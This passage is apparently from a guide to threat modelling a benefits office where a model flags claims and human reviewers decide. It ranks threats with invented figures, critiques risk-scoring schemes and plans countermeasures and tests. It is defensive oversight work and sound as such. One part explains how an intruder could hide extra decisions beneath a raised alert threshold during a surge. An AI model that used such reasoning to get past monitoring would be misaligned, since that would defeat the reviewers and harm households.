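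Next, the group draws the process from the moment the model flags a claim until any appeal ends. The drawing includes the reviewers' connection to the payment system and the legal unit's reports. It excludes claims that the model never flags, and the document names another team to check those.

While drawing the diagram, the IT staff notice that the nightly batch run ignores rejections and flags the same claims again. They correct this at once, because ranking a fault that is so harmful and so easy to fix would waste time.

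The group also records the assumptions behind its estimates: 320 flags a day, 16 of them wrong, three reviewers, four minutes per flag and 220 working days a year. Without pressure to approve, the reviewers miss 2.5 wrong flags a day, as in the earlier signal detection example. The group measures the harm from each threat as the number of wrong stops it would add to those 2.5.

### Nine threats

The group uses STRIDE to search for attacks and STPA to search for failures of control, then adds the participants' own lists. Removing duplicates leaves nine threats.

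| Threat | Condition lost | Deliberate or accidental | How the office would notice | Estimated extra wrong stops (invented) | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen: the file omits documents that arrived overnight | Epistemic access | Accidental | Claimants win appeals with documents the office already had | 1 a day, or 220 a year | Allow no stop order while a document is unread |
| Judgement: pressure to clear the queue makes reviewers demand more evidence before rejecting a flag | Fitting intentions | Accidental | In tests, reviewers reject fewer wrong flags and fewer correct ones | 5.5 a day, or about 1,200 a year | Remove the pressure and agree how much evidence a rejection needs |
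| Judgement: reviewers never hear which decisions failed on appeal | Epistemic access | Accidental | The same mistake recurs in appeals | 0.5 a day, or 110 a year | Send reviewers the results every week |
| Workflow: a surge of genuine claims brings 480 flags a day | Epistemic access | Accidental | More than 45 flags arrive per hour | 9.5 a day for 20 days, or 190 a year | Hold the excess flags and keep paying |
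| Workflow: a reviewer is absent, and unanswered flags count as confirmed at closing time | None; nobody reviews the file | Accidental | Flags remain unanswered at closing time | 3.4 a day for 30 days, or about 100 a year | Keep paying until somebody answers |
| Roles: only the head of the office may pause a faulty model | Causal power | Accidental | Many flags concern people who have just moved house | 20 a day for five days, every second year, or 50 a year | Let a deputy pause it |
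| Roles: a manager limits rejections to 2 per cent | Fitting intentions | Deliberate order, unintended harm | Rejections level off at about six a day | 20% yearly chance of 7.5 a day for 60 days, or 90 a year | Forbid limits on rejections |
| Attack: an intruder uses a reviewer's account | None; the intruder bypasses the reviewers | Deliberate | An account makes an unusual number of decisions | 2% yearly chance of 5,000, or 100 a year | Require a second proof of identity and limit what the account can open |
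| Attack: a bribed reviewer protects fraudulent claims | Fitting intentions | Deliberate | A second reviewer checks a random sample of rejections | None, but an average of 11 improper payments a year | Assign flags at random |

The estimate for bribery assumes a 5 per cent chance each year that a reviewer lets one improper payment through on each of 220 days. Bribery causes no wrong stops, but it belongs on the list because the group named improper payments as a loss.

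The office shouldn't add up the estimates, because some threats overlap. For example, a limit on rejections is one way to pressure reviewers to approve.

### Ranking by expected harm and by the worst case

For each threat, the expected harm is:

- expected wrong stops a year = chance of the threat in a year × wrong stops if it happens

The group believes the pressure on reviewers already exists, so it sets the chance at 100 per cent. The pressure adds 5.5 wrong stops on each of 220 working days, or about 1,200 a year. A stolen account would affect 5,000 households at once, but its chance is 2 per cent, which gives an expected figure of 100. The pressure on reviewers ranks first because it causes wrong stops every working day, even though no single day looks like an emergency.

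An average of 100 wrong stops a year describes the stolen account poorly, however, because the harm would be zero in most years and 5,000 in a bad one. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such theft is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If the legal unit could correct 20 wrong stops a day, it would need 250 working days to correct 5,000, and many families would miss several payments while they waited. The same unit could correct an extra 5.5 a day without falling behind, if the claimants appealed.

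The group therefore makes a second ranking, by the worst year it considers plausible.

| Threat | Expected wrong stops a year | Worst plausible year |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen account | 100 | 5,000, within days |
| Pressure to clear the queue | 1,200 | About 3,000, if reviewers confirm every flag |
| Surge of genuine claims | 190 | About 2,100, if the surge lasts all year |
| Limit on rejections | 90 | 1,650, if the limit lasts all year |
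| No authority to pause the model | 50 | 1,200, if the fault lasts 60 days |

The office can use the expected harm to decide where to spend most of its effort, and the worst cases to decide what it must be able to survive. For instance, it might keep a list of every order from the past month so that it can reverse them all in an afternoon.

None of these estimates deserves much confidence, so the group checks what happens if they are wrong by a factor of ten. If the yearly chance of a stolen account is 20 per cent, its expected harm is 1,000 wrong stops and it moves up to second place. At 0.2 per cent, the expected harm is 10. If the pressure adds only 0.55 wrong stops a day, it causes about 120 a year, which is still just above the original estimate for the stolen account. If the account estimate is ten times too low and the pressure estimate is ten times too high, the account ranks clearly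 higher, with 1,000 wrong stops against 120. The pressure can't be ten times worse than estimated, because the model makes only 16 wrong flags a day.

Six of the nine threats have estimates between 90 and 220. A tenfold error could move any of them from one end of that group to the other, so their exact order is uninformative. The office might as well begin with the cheapest to fix.

The office can also improve one of the two leading estimates more easily than the other. A few weeks of seeded errors would show whether reviewers are under pressure to approve, but no similar test can measure how likely somebody is to steal a login next year.

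### How established schemes score threats

Most published schemes use ratings instead of probability estimates. OWASP's *Risk Rating Methodology* asks the analyst to rate eight factors for likelihood from 0 to 9, including the attackers' skill, their motive, and how easily they could discover and exploit the weakness. The average gives a low, medium or high likelihood. The analyst rates the impact in the same way, then looks up the combination in a grid. A disclaimer on the page mentions long debate about the method and points to more mature ones, including NIST's guide.

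The benefits office would struggle to rate its worst ordinary threat, pressure to clear the queue, with these factors because there is no attacker whose skill or motive it could rate. The standard factors for business impact are financial damage, reputational damage, rule breaches and privacy violations. Wrongly stopping benefits saves the agency money, at least until somebody appeals, so the financial factor would make these errors look harmless. OWASP encourages organisations to add their own factors, and the office would need one for harm to households.

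The choice of impact measure can change a threat's severity rating. In OWASP's worked example, a threat of medium likelihood has a high technical impact but a low business impact, so the grid rates its severity as high on the first measure and low on the second. OWASP prefers the business measure when reliable information is available.

Microsoft developed DREAD, a scheme that averages ratings out of ten for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. According to *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), use of DREAD has declined because the ratings are highly subjective and ignore the organisation's circumstances and existing safeguards. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the most widely used scheme for software weaknesses, scores them from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*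 (2023) cites the criticism that companies often treat its base score as a measure of risk, although it measures only severity.

Other schemes multiply the ratings. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 3. Products of 1 or 2 mean low risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 6 or 9 high. The office might give the pressure on reviewers a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2, for a score of 6. It might give the stolen account a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 3, for a score of 3.

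The pressure ranks first, with twice the score of the stolen account, but the expected harms differ by a factor of twelve. Even the order depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If the three levels of impact were numbered 1, 2 and 10, they would still run from low to high, but the account would score 10 and the pressure 6.

Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that ratings such as "low" and "high" form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances or ratios between the levels. Multiplication is therefore undefined on it, even if the levels are numbered. The protocol paper partly avoids this objection because it uses the product only to look up a category and doesn't treat it as an amount of risk.

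Krisper illustrates the danger with an example of two fuel leaks, taken from earlier work by Louis Anthony Cox and others. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard would rate the small leak medium and the large one high. But the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one. The pressure on reviewers resembles the small leak, and an analyst who rated the severity of each wrong stop separately could easily rank that pressure too low.

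In a mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical grid combining frequency and severity can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a grid can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The office's list has roughly this pattern, because its ordinary failures each affect a few households a day and the stolen account could affect thousands at once.

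The problem may be smaller in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, placed 12 infections spread by blood transfusion in such a grid. The more severe infections were generally rarer, as Cox's argument requires. The "low" category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the real infections with a higher rating also had a higher calculated risk. The researchers found a reversed order only after creating four artificial cases to fill a gap in the data. However, they had few high risks to test. They concluded that a grid should inform decisions but not determine them.

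Established schemes also disagree with each other. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four of them to 600 weaknesses in Microsoft products. After the researchers sorted the scores into categories, any two schemes agreed about as often as they would by chance. Only five weaknesses appeared in the top 100 of all four. Some disagreement is reasonable because the schemes have different purposes. CVSS measures severity, for example, while another scheme estimates the chance that a weakness will be exploited within 30 days. But a security team that followed only one scheme would fix very different things first depending on which one it chose.

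Clear instructions can make people's ratings more consistent. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated threats to a payment system for AI agents using AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI. Their ratings fell in the same severity band as the reference rating in 111 of 120 cases. This shows that the method is repeatable, but all eight could have made the same mistake. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) compared two scoring formulas for AI agents. The formulas ranked the agents in a broadly similar order (correlation 0.73) but gave the same label in only 46 per cent of cases. The paper recommends using its score to decide what to examine first and to notice changes, and warns against using it as an automatic certificate.

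Krisper instead proposes estimating real quantities, each with a range, and simulating the results. The office's 2 per cent is no more accurate than the word "low", since the group guessed both, but other people can challenge a percentage and see what follows if it is wrong. With a range of 0.2 to 20 per cent, the stolen account affects between 10 and 1,000 households a year on average, and the width of that range usefully shows how uncertain the estimate is. A grid is still a quick way to sort a long list of threats before the group estimates the most important ones.

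### Threats that combine

A ranking lists threats separately, but two threats together can do more harm than the sum of their separate estimates. Suppose the reviewers always spend four minutes on a flag and the old rule for unanswered flags still applies. One absence then leaves 80 flags unanswered at closing time, and a surge leaves 120. If both happen on the same day, 240 remain, which is 40 more than the sum of the two. About 12 of those flags would be wrong.

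A surge can also hide an attack. Suppose software alerts the security staff whenever an account makes more than 130 decisions in a day. Each of the three reviewers normally makes about 107 but makes 160 during the surge, so all three accounts set off the alert every day, and the staff raise the limit to 200. An intruder could now make 40 extra decisions a day through one account without setting off the alert, or 800 during a surge of 20 working days. If nobody lowers the limit afterwards, the intruder could make about 93 a day once reviewers return to their normal pace.

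A surge occupies only 20 of 220 working days, but an intruder who knows about the backlog can wait for it. Multiplying the chance of a surge by the chance of a theft would therefore be a mistake. The office could instead set an alert for any decision on a claim outside the reviewer's assigned files. This alert would work equally well on quiet and busy days.

Accidental causes combine too. Rismani and colleagues mention harm caused jointly by a gap in the data and a user's misunderstanding. For each pair of threats, the group can ask whether one makes the other more likely, more harmful or harder to notice. Nine threats form 36 pairs, which take three hours to review at five minutes each.

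### Choosing countermeasures

The office starts with fixes that take no reviewer time, although none of them addresses the top threat on its list. It keeps paying claimants until somebody answers their flags, forbids limits on rejections, and gives a deputy the authority to pause the model.

Removing the pressure to clear the queue is a harder choice because the reviewers would make about 1,200 fewer wrong stops a year but let about 9,000 more improper payments continue. The change is worth making if the managers and the claimants' representatives agree that a wrong stop is as bad as ten improper payments, but not if they agree it is only as bad as five. Showing the reviewers new documents is a better fix because it helps them tell wrong flags from correct ones, which can reduce both kinds of mistake.

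The office can reduce the damage from a stolen account as well as the chance of it. The estimate of 5,000 assumes that a reviewer's account can open every claim. If the account could open only the flags assigned to that reviewer, an intruder who went unnoticed for five working days could wrongly stop fewer than 30 payments, because the model assigns each reviewer only five or six wrong flags a day. The intruder could still let about 500 improper payments continue.

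A countermeasure can also create a new threat. Suppose a manager proposes a second approval screen that asks reviewers to check their decision again before a payment stops. Reviewers who aren't under pressure confirm about 258 flags a day, so at 30 seconds each, the second screen would take 129 minutes. The office also plans to use 12 test files a day, which would take another 48 minutes. The total is 177 minutes, but the reviewers have only 160 to spare, even if they take no breaks.

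The reviewers would have to leave about four flags unanswered or hurry through the others. They would probably develop approval fatigue, and managers might trust the decisions more because somebody had approved each one twice. The group adds this threat to the list and changes the proposal to show the second screen only for the 40 flags that could cause the most hardship, which would take 20 minutes a day.

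### Setting the tests

The group decides in advance what result would show that a countermeasure has failed, and names a person to run each test.

| Countermeasure | Test | Result that counts as failure (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pressure to approve | Add six seeded errors and six correct flags a day | Reviewers catch fewer than 150 of 200 errors |
| Keep paying until somebody answers | Leave invented claims unanswered at closing time | Any payment stops |
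| Let a deputy pause the model | Hold a surprise exercise while the head of the office is away | The pause takes longer than an hour |
| Limit what an account can open | Ask a red team to open a claim outside a reviewer's assigned files | The claim opens |

In the first test, reviewers who aren't under pressure should catch about 168 of the 200 errors, and reviewers under pressure about 100. A limit of 150 is far enough from both numbers that chance alone is unlikely to decide the result.

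The office should also test the threat model itself. After a year, it can compare every serious error and successful appeal with the list of threats. If half of these errors and appeals came from causes nobody had listed, the group missed important threats, even if every countermeasure passed its test.

### When to repeat the analysis

The office can use the written assumptions to decide when to review the threat model, because a change in any of them alters some of the estimates.

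A new model can make different mistakes, so the catch rate for the old model's errors is weak evidence of how many of the new model's errors reviewers will catch. Even a better model needs a new analysis, because if it made only 8 wrong flags a day, each reviewer would see fewer than three and might stop expecting any. The office should also redo the analysis if the model is retrained, gets a large update or is used for another benefit.

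Greater autonomy changes the diagram as well as the numbers. Suppose the agency lets the model stop small payments itself while reviewers monitor it. The office can no longer protect claimants by continuing to pay them until somebody answers, because the model doesn't wait for an answer. The office would need another safeguard, such as a delay before each stop takes effect.

With two reviewers instead of three, 80 flags a day would go unanswered throughout the year. Under the old closing-time rule, this would add about 740 wrong stops a year and move the threat from the middle of the list to second place. Under the new rule, the households wrongly stopped under the old one would keep their money, but about 76 correct flags a day would also wait, and the backlog would grow by a full day's work every four days. The head of the office should therefore ask for a new analysis before agreeing to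 cut the third reviewer's post.

The office should also repeat the analysis once a year, because some changes are too gradual to prompt a review. For example, reviewers may slowly lose skill, and managers may grant a few more exceptions every month.

The group should hold a review immediately after an incident or near miss, whether at the office or at another agency with a similar system. If the threat was on the list, the group has to find out whether it underestimated the threat or the countermeasure failed. If the threat wasn't on the list, the group should ask who could have known about it and invite that person to the next meeting.
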